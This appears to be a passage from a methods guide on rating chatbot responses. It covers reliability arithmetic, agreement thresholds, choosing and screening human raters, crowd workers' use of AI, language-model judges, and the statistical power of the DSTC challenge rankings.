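Suppose the ratings of one system's responses have a variance of 1, of which 0.3 reflects real differences between the responses and 0.7 comes from raters and noise. The evaluator has three ratings for each of 200 responses, from many workers who each rated only a few. The standard error of the system's average is √((0.3 + 0.7/3) / 200) = 0.05. The difference between two such systems has a standard error of about 0.07, so a lead of 0.2 would be convincing, even though the reliability of a single response's average rating is only 0.56.

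The best way to allocate a fixed number of ratings therefore depends on the purpose. With the same 600 ratings, the evaluator could have 600 responses rated once each, and the standard error would fall to √(1/600) = 0.04. This design is better for comparing systems but worse for finding bad responses or checking a model judge response by response. It also leaves no way to measure agreement, unless the evaluator collects a few repeated ratings.

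The reliability of system averages depends on how much the systems differ, even when the raters are equally good. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the three-rating design gives a reliability of 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.05²) = 0.94. If the systems are as close as the DSTC9 finalists, whose average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.035 after removing the detection penalty, the same design gives about 0.3.

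Rating more responses does not reduce the error from differences in rater severity if each system has its own few raters. Suppose three people rate all of system A's responses, three others rate all of system B's, and severity varies between raters with a variance of 0.2. Severity then adds a typical error of √(2 × 0.2 / 3) = 0.37 points to the difference between the systems. Having the same people rate both systems would remove this error.

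### What counts as good enough

Many researchers compare their coefficient with a fixed scale. In 1977, Landis and Koch called kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a useful guide. Such rules remain common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong.

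Other coefficients have their own guidelines. A common one for intraclass correlations (ICCs) calls values below 0.50 poor, those from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and those above 0.75 good. Krippendorff's usual minimum for tentative conclusions is an alpha of 0.67. For the accuracy ratings of the film recommendations, the ICC is poor for a single rating (0.30) and moderate for the average of five (0.69). Wong and Paritosh leave open whether averages should meet the same cut-offs as single ratings.

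*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa are not comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels for kappa are inappropriate for AC1. The AC1 of 0.73 for appropriateness in the customer-review study is therefore not "substantial" agreement in their sense.

One advantage of a fixed cut-off is that researchers who commit to it before collecting ratings can't find reasons afterwards to accept whatever they get. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide that reviews the dispute, cites critics who consider universal cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks and would instead compare a result with the one obtained by repeating the same task.

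For chatbot ratings, the critics of fixed cut-offs have the better case, because most agreement coefficients depend on the responses as well as the raters. Suppose raters and noise contribute a variance of 0.5. If the responses range from terrible to excellent, with a variance of 1.0, the reliability of one rating is 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67. If the same people later rate better chatbots whose responses are all fairly good, with a variance of 0.2, the reliability falls to 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29. The second evaluation would fail a fixed cut-off, although the raters are as precise as before.

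A target based on the decision the evaluator has to make is more useful. Comparing two systems requires a small enough standard error, while removing individual bad responses requires reliable scores for single responses. The evaluator can still set these targets in advance.

Any coefficient also needs a confidence interval, particularly in a small pilot. Hughes gives an example with 12 items and four raters in which alpha is 0.74, but the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 1.00. The raters gave four different answers to one item, and leaving it out raises alpha to 0.86. With a strict cut-off of 0.80, the result would have depended on that single item.

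### When raters have reason to disagree

Reliability formulas treat disagreement as error. James reviews a growing literature that treats some disagreement as information about unclear instructions, ambiguous material or real differences in taste.

This applies more to appropriateness than to accuracy. If the snippet gives the price of parking as $25 and the chatbot says "$15", a rater who gives it full marks for accuracy has made a mistake. But if the chatbot replies, "Twenty-five bucks a day, my friend! Want me to grab you that room?", some guests would like it and others would find it irritating. If five of ten raters give it a 5 and five give it a 1, the average is 3, the same as for a dull reply that everyone rates 3. The average alone would not show a hotel which kind of reply it was getting.

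Adding raters makes the average of 3 more reliable, but it still doesn't match any rater's opinion. James recommends reporting the spread of the labels along with the coefficient and checking whether particular groups of raters differ systematically. Studies of chatbot ratings could easily add the number of responses that received both a 1 and a 5.

However, raters may also disagree because they are careless or the question is vague, so the evaluator should look for evidence before calling a disagreement legitimate. One test is to have the raters score the divisive responses again a week later. If those who disliked the chatty reply still dislike it, and also mark down other chatty replies, they have a stable preference. If different people give the 1s and 5s the second time, most of the disagreement was noise.

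Written reasons also help explain disagreement. Raters who give the same reason but different scores are using the scale differently, and clearer descriptions of its points may fix that. If one rater objects to the slang and another finds it friendly, rewriting the instructions to force agreement would raise the coefficient by imposing the evaluator's taste. That may be right for a hotel with a formal house style, which can tell raters to mark slang down. An evaluator who wants to know how guests in general would react should leave the instructions alone and report the disagreement.

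## Choosing, training and checking the raters

Clear instructions and a well-chosen coefficient cannot fix ratings from people who lack the necessary knowledge or do not read the responses. Evaluators can choose from six kinds of rater.

| Raters | Well suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Checking a response against a short snippet, or reacting as an ordinary reader | Payment per task rewards speed |
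| Students | Long conversations, including ones they hold themselves | They are similar in age and education |
| Developers | Finding faults to repair | They may see differences that users would not |
| Trained annotators | Rules with many exceptions | Training takes time and may teach the evaluator's own taste |
| Subject experts | Facts that no snippet covers | They are scarce and expensive, and also disagree |
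| Language models | Very large numbers of responses | They may share blind spots with the chatbots they rate |

### Four groups rating the same conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, reused the conversations from their ABC-Eval study, in which students had talked to four chatbots. They compared ratings from the 46 students who had held the conversations, eight other students, 32 crowd workers with good records, and three developers who had worked on a different chatbot. Each group scored eight qualities from 1 to 5.

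For every pair of chatbots, the researchers divided the difference in average scores by the spread of the ratings. The table gives the average size of these scaled differences for five of the qualities.

| Quality | Students who chatted | Other students | Crowd workers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Informativeness | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Freedom from contradictions | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
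| Grammar | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| Overall quality | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The size of the differences between chatbots depended on which group rated them. Developers saw gaps in informativeness nearly three times as large as crowd workers did. The study does not compare the groups' rankings, so it does not establish that any group would have chosen a different winner.

Some of the developers' larger gaps may be due to random error, which makes gaps look bigger in small samples. The developers rated only 177 conversations, about 44 per chatbot. Random error could explain the small difference in overall quality, but it is unlikely to explain the one in grammar. Three people from one project may also share an unusual dislike of bad grammar.

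Students who had held the conversations saw almost no difference in how often the chatbots contradicted themselves, while all three groups of outsiders saw a difference. Finch and colleagues suggest that outsiders judge such qualities more objectively because they did not take part in the conversation. The WikiChat users who praised conversations full of errors fit the same pattern. An evaluator who wants accuracy ratings should therefore not rely on the people who were chatting.

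For relevance, the rated quality closest to appropriateness, crowd workers and both groups of students saw gaps of the same size between chatbots. But they did not agree about individual conversations, and Krippendorff's alpha between crowd workers and the other students was only 0.10. Swapping one group for the other may therefore be safe for comparing chatbots but not for picking out bad conversations.

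The choice of rater group mattered more when they picked the better of two conversations. On overall quality, the average gap was 0.14 for crowd workers and 0.69 for developers. Finch and colleagues recommend ratings over pairwise choice for this reason, and advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people would think.

### Where crowd workers and experts differ

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared crowd workers with three communication specialists from their own team. In each of the 200 conversations, one person described a problem and another offered support. Raters answered three to nine of 21 questions about each conversation.

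The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts' middle rating and the crowd's average rating. The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but the median of the 21 values published in the paper is 0.33. The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

In one conversation, the person offering support wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal difficulty as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but three others thought it validated the other person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect the workers gave credit for good intentions.

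Agreement depended heavily on the question. The first three rows below come from the same 50 conversations, and the model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Question | Pairs of experts | Crowd and experts | Model and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response appropriate and on topic? | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Does it show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
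| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The low overall agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well the crowd judges appropriateness. On the question directly about appropriateness, the crowd matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other. This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the middle rating of three experts is less noisy than one expert's rating, and 50 conversations are too few for precise figures. Still, people evidently can recognise an off-topic reply without knowing a theory of communication.

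The crowd's leniency is more likely to carry over. In the film study, workers who could not see the earlier messages also gave responses the benefit of the doubt. If leniency raises every score equally, the ranking of the chatbots stays the same. But poor scores have more room to rise than good ones. If experts would give two chatbots 2.5 and 4.5 for appropriateness and a lenient crowd gives them 3.5 and 4.6, the gap shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.1.

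The experts' authority on empathy does not extend as easily to judging appropriateness. Researchers have theories of what makes support empathic, but no profession decides what a hotel guest finds natural. Even on empathy, the crowd sometimes came closer than the experts to the views of the people who had received the support. Those people rated six qualities, and the median kappa with their ratings was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both the recipients' and the crowd's ratings. Experts are still the right judges of appropriateness where a field has its own conventions, as on a crisis line.

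Whether raters need to be experts to judge accuracy depends on the evidence they use. Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, collected thousands of judgments of whether statements were true and found that crowd workers often agreed with experts. Checking a parking charge against one line of text is easier still. But a crowd worker using a drug leaflet may not realize that two differently worded warnings mean the same thing, as a pharmacist would.

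### Controls, from recruitment to payment

Evaluators usually combine several quality controls, because each catches a different problem.

The first step is *qualification*, in which evaluators use a platform's filters to admit only workers with, for example, a particular first language or a high approval rate for past work. A language requirement helps with rating appropriateness because fluent speakers are more likely to notice an odd phrase. The approval rate is a weak filter because researchers approve almost everything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that researchers on Prolific approved 99.7% of submissions completed without AI help and 99.6% of those completed with it.

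Paid training with feedback catches misunderstandings, such as the belief that a snippet contradicts every fact it does not mention. The WikiChat researchers gave workers eight examples of special cases and seven practice tasks. One researcher then checked their work periodically, sent feedback, and added examples where needed.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that training did not close the gap between workers and experts, but their evidence is weak. Agreement between the experts and workers with up to an hour of training was 0.37, 0.51 and 0.70 on three questions. On the question with 0.70 agreement, pairs of experts agreed with each other less, at 0.35 to 0.56. No untrained group rated the same conversations, so the study did not isolate the effect of training. An evaluator can measure that effect in a pilot by training a random half of the workers and comparing the two halves.

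*Screening items* test whether workers have learned the rules. WikiChat's workers had to score 90% on 22 test tasks before they could start, which meant at least 20 correct answers if each task counted equally. A worker's chance of passing depends on how often they are right in the long run.

| Worker's true accuracy | Chance of getting at least 20 of 22 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 62% |
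| 95% | 91% |

More than a third of workers whose true accuracy equals the pass mark would fail the test. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 20 are 80% accurate, 40 are 90% accurate and 40 are 95% accurate. About 64 pass, and their average accuracy is 92%, only two percentage points above the average for all applicants. The test is much more useful if many applicants are guessing, since hardly any of them will pass.

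The answers also need to vary. If 20 of the 22 claims are supported by the evidence, someone can pass by choosing "supported" every time.

A strict screening test for appropriateness can exclude raters for having different tastes. If the answer key gives a hotel chatbot's reply, "Twenty-five bucks a day, my friend!", a 2, raters who like chatty service will fail. The remaining raters will agree closely but will no longer represent the hotel's guests. Screening items for appropriateness should cover only clear cases, such as a chatbot asking which city the user is visiting just after the user has said Boston.

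*Attention checks*, such as an instruction to choose 2 for one item, catch raters who have stopped reading. Failing one does not prove that a worker is dishonest or a bot. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* points out that people's attention lapses even when they are watching something for fun. In a long task, removing everyone who misses a single check will therefore exclude some careful raters.

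*Known-bad responses* are harder to recognise as checks than an explicit instruction, and they can test the criterion being rated. In the accuracy task, a fluent answer with the wrong price works well, because a rater who gives it a 5 has not compared it with the snippet. In the appropriateness task, a distractor from another conversation serves the same purpose.

Several checks separate careful raters from random clickers much better than one does. Suppose a rater passes a check by giving a deliberately bad response a 1 or a 2 on a five-point scale, and careful raters do this 95% of the time. Someone who clicks at random passes 40% of the time. With six checks and one mistake allowed, about 4% of random clickers pass and about 3% of careful raters fail.

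*Time limits* identify raters who answer too quickly to have read the text. At 240 words a minute, a snippet and response totaling 60 words take about 15 seconds to read, so someone who averages four seconds is not reading them. The evaluator should set the minimum from a pilot, since later items in the same conversation take less time. A strict maximum does more harm because it removes careful readers and people who use assistive software.

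Minimum completion times do not screen out workers who consult a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin had 250 people complete a survey about drones. The people they suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

*Caps per worker* limit the damage one person can do. Suppose an evaluation needs 1,800 ratings, and one worker scores everything a point too low. If that worker gives 600 of the ratings, the overall average falls by 0.33 points. With a cap of 30 ratings, it falls by less than 0.02. But the evaluator then has to train more people and has fewer ratings from each to estimate their severity. A cap also fails if one person controls several accounts. In Xu and Malkin's study, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the standard version had closely related internet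 addresses, while none of those on Prolific did.

Fair pay affects which workers stay. An evaluator who pays $0.20 for a task expected to take a minute is offering $12 an hour. A careful worker who needs two minutes earns $6 an hour and may leave, while one who skims and finishes in 30 seconds earns $24. The evaluator should base the payment on how long careful workers took in a pilot, and pay for training and screening.

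There is also an ethical reason to pay raters well. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the platform full-time after a serious illness made working from home necessary, and rejects the argument that workers freely chose low pay. But better pay does not necessarily prevent AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI assistance was more common in better-paid studies, even after adjusting for study length.

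*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improved survey data but that no single method was reliable. Because no combination of controls is perfect, evaluators should set the rules for excluding raters in advance, report how many they excluded, and give the results with and without those raters, so that readers can see whether a chatbot leads only after the exclusions.

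### Workers who ask a chatbot

A rater can paste the snippet and the response into a chatbot, ask for a score, and submit that score, so that a language model's rating is recorded as a person's.

Sehgal and colleagues used donated records to measure how often crowd workers use ChatGPT in their tasks. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

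The true rate could be higher, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT use, and about three-quarters of these workers said they also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker does.

Surveys of workers give larger numbers because they count people rather than submissions, so someone who used AI in one study out of 500 still counts as a user. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a broader sample directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a Prolific study. A method that concealed individual answers gave 14%. In earlier research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users reported using language models in some of their survey work.

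Suspected AI use also differs by platform. Xu and Malkin collected their data in July and August 2025 and looked mainly for participants who copied survey text and pasted in long answers. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They suspected five of all 150 Prolific participants, who included people given a longer version or asked not to use AI. They suspected nobody who was asked not to use AI, but the numbers are too small to show that asking works.

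Some workers may hand the whole task to an AI agent, a program that operates the browser itself. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study in which 16% of Mechanical Turk data appeared to come from chatbots, with very little evidence of agents on most other platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives higher figures, with between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failing its tests for AI. Some of them were certainly human, since 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person also failed, but that error rate is too low to explain most of the failures.

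#### Why detection works poorly for ratings

Most detection methods need typed answers. Prolific offers a check that looks for 15 kinds of behavior, such as pasting text and switching tabs, but works only on free-text questions. About half of the assisted submissions in the study by Sehgal and colleagues included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which the check does not cover.

Prolific reports that 98.7% of the typed answers its check flagged in testing involved AI, and that the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers. The first figure depends on how common AI use was in the test, so it may not hold in other studies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions involve AI, as in the study of donated histories, and the check catches all 10. It would also wrongly flag 0.6% of the other 990, or about 6. Only 10 of the 16 flagged submissions, or 63%, would then involve AI, and refusing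 to pay for all 16 would leave six honest workers unpaid.

Tab switching is an even weaker signal for accuracy raters who are told to search the web. Disabling copying and pasting can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. In another 14%, the keystroke record was missing, which suggests that some participants had disabled the tracking.

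Human readers detected AI use fairly well in that study. Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also copied and pasted suspiciously or admitted to using AI, but the readers missed 11 others. A question meant as an attention check, which asked for the shape of a red ball, also helped detect AI use. Among suspected AI users, 80% called the ball a sphere or spherical, while most others said "round" or "a circle". Such clues will probably not last, since a worker can ask a chatbot to answer casually.

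Researchers seldom use specialized tools to detect AI-written answers from crowd workers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing such answers. Of those 44, 17 had rejected submissions, but only five had used automated detectors. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) found that automated classifiers, behavioral signs and workers' own reports gave different estimates of AI use.

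#### What AI help does to a rating

AI help is a particular problem for accuracy raters because it discourages them from admitting that they cannot tell. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People who could see or request the advice almost never declined to answer. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect but did not remove it.

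In a chatbot evaluation, raters who use AI help could rarely choose "cannot tell" and instead mark claims that the snippet does not mention as supported. AI help also undermines any comparison between human raters and a model judge, because agreement between the two will look higher than it is if some of the "human" scores come from a similar model.

At a rate of 1%, neither effect would matter much for a system's average. A few heavy users could still spoil the ratings of individual responses, which is another reason for a cap. Sensible precautions are to prohibit AI explicitly, ask about its use at the end without threatening anyone's pay, and require a short typed reason for a few ratings. The evaluator can then look for workers with several warning signs instead of rejecting anyone for just one. Sehgal and colleagues similarly recommend combining evidence about each worker across studies.

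### Language models as raters

Many evaluators now openly use language models as raters. The empathy study gives good reason both to use them and to be cautious, because Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did overall, but less closely on whether a response was appropriate and on topic. Newer models may do better, but a model that rates well on average across many qualities may still do poorly on the one the evaluator needs.

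*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots support users' control over their own decisions, for instance by asking clarifying questions or correcting misinformation. OpenAI's o3 model scored each response out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list. To check these scores, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 assessments per response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 between o3 and the average human score, but only 0.32 between each person and the average of the others.

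The model o3 did better than one worker and about as well as a small panel would, so the result does not mean that it was better than the crowd as a whole. The panel comparison is a rough estimate that treats the two alphas as correlations. If one person matches the average of about four others at 0.32, the reliability of a single rating is about 0.20, and that of an average of five is about 0.57. A second panel of five workers would therefore match the first at about 0.57, almost the same as o3.

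Agreement does not show that the scores are correct. Suppose 100 answers include ten that are fluent but wrong, and the crowd accepts all ten while judging the other 90 correctly. A model judge that makes the same ten mistakes agrees with the crowd on all 100 answers, while one that judges every answer correctly agrees on only 90. An evaluator who uses the crowd as the standard will therefore choose the worse judge.

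Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowd workers are not a source of ground truth on these behaviors. When the researchers inspected cases where the workers and the model disagreed, they tended to side with the model, perhaps because the workers had little time or relevant knowledge. But the researchers had also written the scoring rules the model applied. Independent experts who did not know which score came from the model would have been a stronger check.

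In HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of chatbots' health advice, physicians judged whether responses met specific criteria, and the researchers compared GPT-4.1's judgments with theirs. In five of seven areas, the model agreed with the physicians more than the average physician agreed with colleagues. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a crowd, because the physicians had relevant training. But the physicians also disagreed with each other, so matching them doesn't prove that a particular judgment is right.

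Model judges also need separate questions for separate qualities. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models answer requests using a long document. Model judges first assessed whether a response adequately answered the request, then whether the document supported everything in it, and a response had to pass both tests. Without the first test, a chatbot asked about the price of hotel parking could get full marks for "The hotel has a parking policy," which the document supports but which doesn't answer the question.

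The first FACTS test is closer to judging usefulness than appropriateness, because a clumsy response can still answer the request. The researchers averaged the verdicts of three models from different companies, since a model may favor its own responses. Averaging reduces that bias but does not remove mistakes that all three models make.

The safest way to check a model judge is to give it responses whose faults the evaluator already knows, such as the 160 answers from the two-by-two test. If the judge gives fluent wrong answers higher accuracy scores than awkward wrong ones, it has the same bias as the human raters, and its agreement with them does not show that its scores are accurate.

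## Turning ratings into a ranking

The evaluator averages each system's ratings and ranks the systems by their averages. Three rounds of the Dialog System Technology Challenge show how small a difference between systems these averages can support. They also show that a score means little outside the evaluation that produced it.

### Reference responses in three rounds

The organizers repeated the two rating tasks from DSTC9 in DSTC10 (2022), with spoken conversations, and in DSTC11 (2023), with the customer-review data from Zhao and colleagues. *Task-Oriented Conversational Modeling with Subjective Knowledge Track in DSTC11* (Kim, Gella and colleagues, 2023) reports the DSTC11 round. In every round, raters also scored reference responses from people.

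| | Reference, accuracy | Reference, appropriateness | Reference, average | Best system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC9 | 4.59 | 4.45 | 4.52 | 4.39 |
| DSTC10 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.53 | 3.42 |
| DSTC11 | 2.92 | 3.64 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 240 items from the DSTC11 test set | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.60 | 4.24 |

Human responses scored a full point lower in DSTC10 than in DSTC9. Raters used the same two criteria and the same scale, but the material had changed. Kim and colleagues illustrate the change with two replies about a hotel's parking charge. In a typed conversation, the agent replies, "It would cost 25 dollars per day." In a spoken one, the transcript reads "sure okay this hotel charges twenty five dollars per day". A speech recognizer transcribed the user turns in the spoken conversations, making about 26 errors per 100 words.

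A system's average rating can fall without the system getting worse. The DSTC9 baseline averaged 3.83 in its own round and 2.77 in the next, and the penalty for missed turns explains only about half the drop. Without that penalty, all eight DSTC10 finalists score at least as high as the human responses, which suggests raters disliked reading transcribed speech. The winning team had made little effort to imitate transcribed speech.

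The DSTC11 scores are harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues had already collected ratings of reference responses from the same test set, using the same definitions of appropriateness and accuracy. In this task, an accurate response reflects the balance of opinion in the reviews. Their averages were higher than DSTC11's by 1.06 points for appropriateness and 1.58 for accuracy. The difference could have several causes.

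Zhao and colleagues used 240 of the 2,799 test items, but random selection cannot explain the gap. Even if the scores had a standard deviation of 2, about the largest possible on this scale, the standard error of a 240-item average would be only 2 / √240 = 0.13. The sample could explain the gap only if those items were unusually easy for some reason other than chance.

The raters in the earlier study came from the same pre-qualified group that had collected the data. They knew what the instructions required of a response, and some may have written the responses they were rating. Kim and colleagues specify three crowd workers per item for DSTC11 but don't say how they chose them.

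The earlier raters compared each human response with six automatic ones on the same screen. One of these was a sentence copied at random from a relevant review, which averaged 2.65 for appropriateness. Almost any response sounds natural next to one that crude, and the DSTC11 finalists included nothing like it.

In DSTC11, the gaps between responses shrank along with the scores, which stricter workers alone would not explain, since they would lower every score by a similar amount. In the earlier study, human responses beat those of T5, a language model, by 0.63 points for accuracy and 0.30 for appropriateness. The DSTC11 baseline also used T5 and had the harder task of finding the reviews itself, yet it trailed the human responses by only 0.05 and 0.01. Random clicking would shrink the gaps, but if random clicks average 3, mixing them with ratings that average 4.50 would give an average above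 3, not 2.92. There was probably more than one cause, and the published averages are not enough to separate them.

Evaluators can compare rounds by including the same 100 old responses in each new round. If the ratings of those responses drop by a point, the raters or the setting has changed. If the gap between the ratings of the best and worst of them also narrows, the new ratings distinguish less well between good and bad responses.

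### Seven finalists within 0.018 points

The DSTC11 organizers ranked the finalists by the average in the fourth column. The last column is an automatic measure of how well each system selected the relevant review sentences.

| | Accuracy | Appropriateness | Average | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference responses | 2.9189 | 3.6422 | 3.2806 | |
| Team 6 | 2.9095 | 3.6596 | 3.2846 | 0.839 |
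| Team 8 | 2.9005 | 3.6535 | 3.2770 | 0.819 |
| Team 13 | 2.9100 | 3.6321 | 3.2710 | 0.852 |
| Team 2 | 2.8908 | 3.6487 | 3.2697 | 0.797 |
| Team 7 | 2.9046 | 3.6348 | 3.2697 | 0.834 |
| Team 12 | 2.8856 | 3.6518 | 3.2687 | 0.787 |
| Team 14 | 2.8912 | 3.6427 | 3.2670 | 0.794 |
| Baseline | 2.8715 | 3.6348 | 3.2531 | 0.789 |

The winner leads by 0.0076 points. Each response has six ratings, three per task, so one rater giving one extra point on every 22nd response would produce that lead.

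The lead can be tested using the difference between the two systems' scores on each item. Kim and colleagues do not report how much these differences vary, but assuming a standard deviation of 0.8, the average difference has a standard error of 0.8 / √2,799 = 0.015. The lead is half that, and two equally good systems would end up at least that far apart about 60% of the time. The gap between first and seventh, 0.018, could also be due to chance, since seven equally good systems would typically spread over about 0.03.

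*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

For this lead, n = 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.0076², or about 87,000 items, 31 times the size of the test set.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.8 is plausible. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates the sources of variation in several large sets of ratings. With three raters per item, its estimates imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 for a single quality on a five-point scale, and somewhat less for the average of two qualities. Even if the true standard deviation were 0.5, the evaluation would need about 34,000 items.

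The accuracy scores may be less noisy than that, and they probably contain some real information about the systems despite the tiny gaps. Selection predicted accuracy in the earlier rounds, and in DSTC11 the seven teams rank in the same order on both measures, except that teams 2 and 14 swap places. A random order would match this closely only about once in 700 tries. Team 13 was best on both measures but finished third because it came last for appropriateness.

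Team 6 also scored 0.004 points higher than the human responses, but this is no evidence that it answers better than people do. Five of the seven finalists scored higher than the human responses for appropriateness and none did for accuracy, and these differences are as small as those between teams.

The overview papers for the three rounds do not report how closely the raters agreed, and the DSTC11 paper does not report a significance test either. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the finalists were nearly equal or the raters were too inconsistent to separate them.

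### Ratings against direct comparison

In DSTC9, Kim and colleagues mark the appropriateness score and overall average of the winner, team 19, as significant at the 1% level, but not its accuracy score. They used a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error. In a follow-up on the top two teams, three workers saw both responses and chose the more appropriate or the more accurate one, and the majority decided. The two teams were comparable on appropriateness, but team 19 was more accurate.

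The paper does not specify which team each t-test compared with the winner, so the two methods may only appear to have reached opposite conclusions about the same systems. If each test used the team with the next-best score, the accuracy test involved team 15, which trailed by only 0.012 points. The runner-up, team 3, trailed by 0.044 points for accuracy and 0.029 for appropriateness. If both tests used team 3 and only the appropriateness gap was significant, the accuracy ratings must have been considerably noisier, but it is at least as likely that nobody tested team 3's accuracy gap.

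The methods can also produce different rankings for a legitimate reason, because averages reflect the size of each difference and pairwise choices reflect only its direction. Suppose two systems answer 100 questions. System A is better by one point on 30 of them, system B is better by two points on 20, and they tie on the rest. B's average is higher by (40 − 30) / 100 = 0.1 points, but A wins 30 comparisons to 20. For accuracy, the average is usually more useful, since an invented price matters more than a missing detail. Neither result is strong evidence by itself. If a fair coin were tossed 50 times, the split would be at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five.

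Kim and colleagues do not report a significance test for the pairwise result. An evaluator who runs a pairwise follow-up should publish the wins, losses and ties, because leaving out the ties can make two nearly identical systems look very different.

### How many items and how many raters

Before collecting ratings, the evaluator should decide the smallest difference that matters, then calculate the number of items needed to detect it. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and 80% power, the formula gives the following numbers of items.

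| Difference to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 502 |
| 0.05 | 2,007 |
| 0.02 | 12,544 |

Detecting a rating difference half as large takes four times as many items. The evaluator can choose every figure in the sample-size formula except the standard deviation, which can be roughly estimated from a pilot of 50 to 100 items.

Most published evaluations are too small for the differences they report. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* found that 69% of the rating experiments it examined from a 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer. A survey cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* found that only 23% of papers on generated text tested their results for significance, and 13% stated a hypothesis. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that when two summarization systems were one or two points apart on an automatic measure of word overlap, a comparison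 using 100 human-rated examples had only about a 20% chance of showing a significant difference, and one using 500 had about a 50% chance.

Small studies also overestimate the leads they detect. With 100 items and the same standard deviation, the standard error is 0.08, so a lead has to exceed 0.16 to be significant. If one system's true lead is 0.05, the study can detect it only if the measured lead is more than three times the true one.

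Rating more items does not reduce every source of error. Some raters like one system's style better than others do, perhaps because it is chattier, and they carry that preference from item to item. In the noisier of two scenarios in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, this preference has a standard deviation of 0.44 points across raters on a five-point scale. If only three people do all the rating, it contributes a standard error of 0.44 / √3 = 0.25 points to the comparison, however many items they rate.

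The next table shows the smallest difference between two systems that each design can detect with 80% power, calculated from that scenario's estimates. In every design, three people rate each item.

| Raters in total | Items | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.11 |

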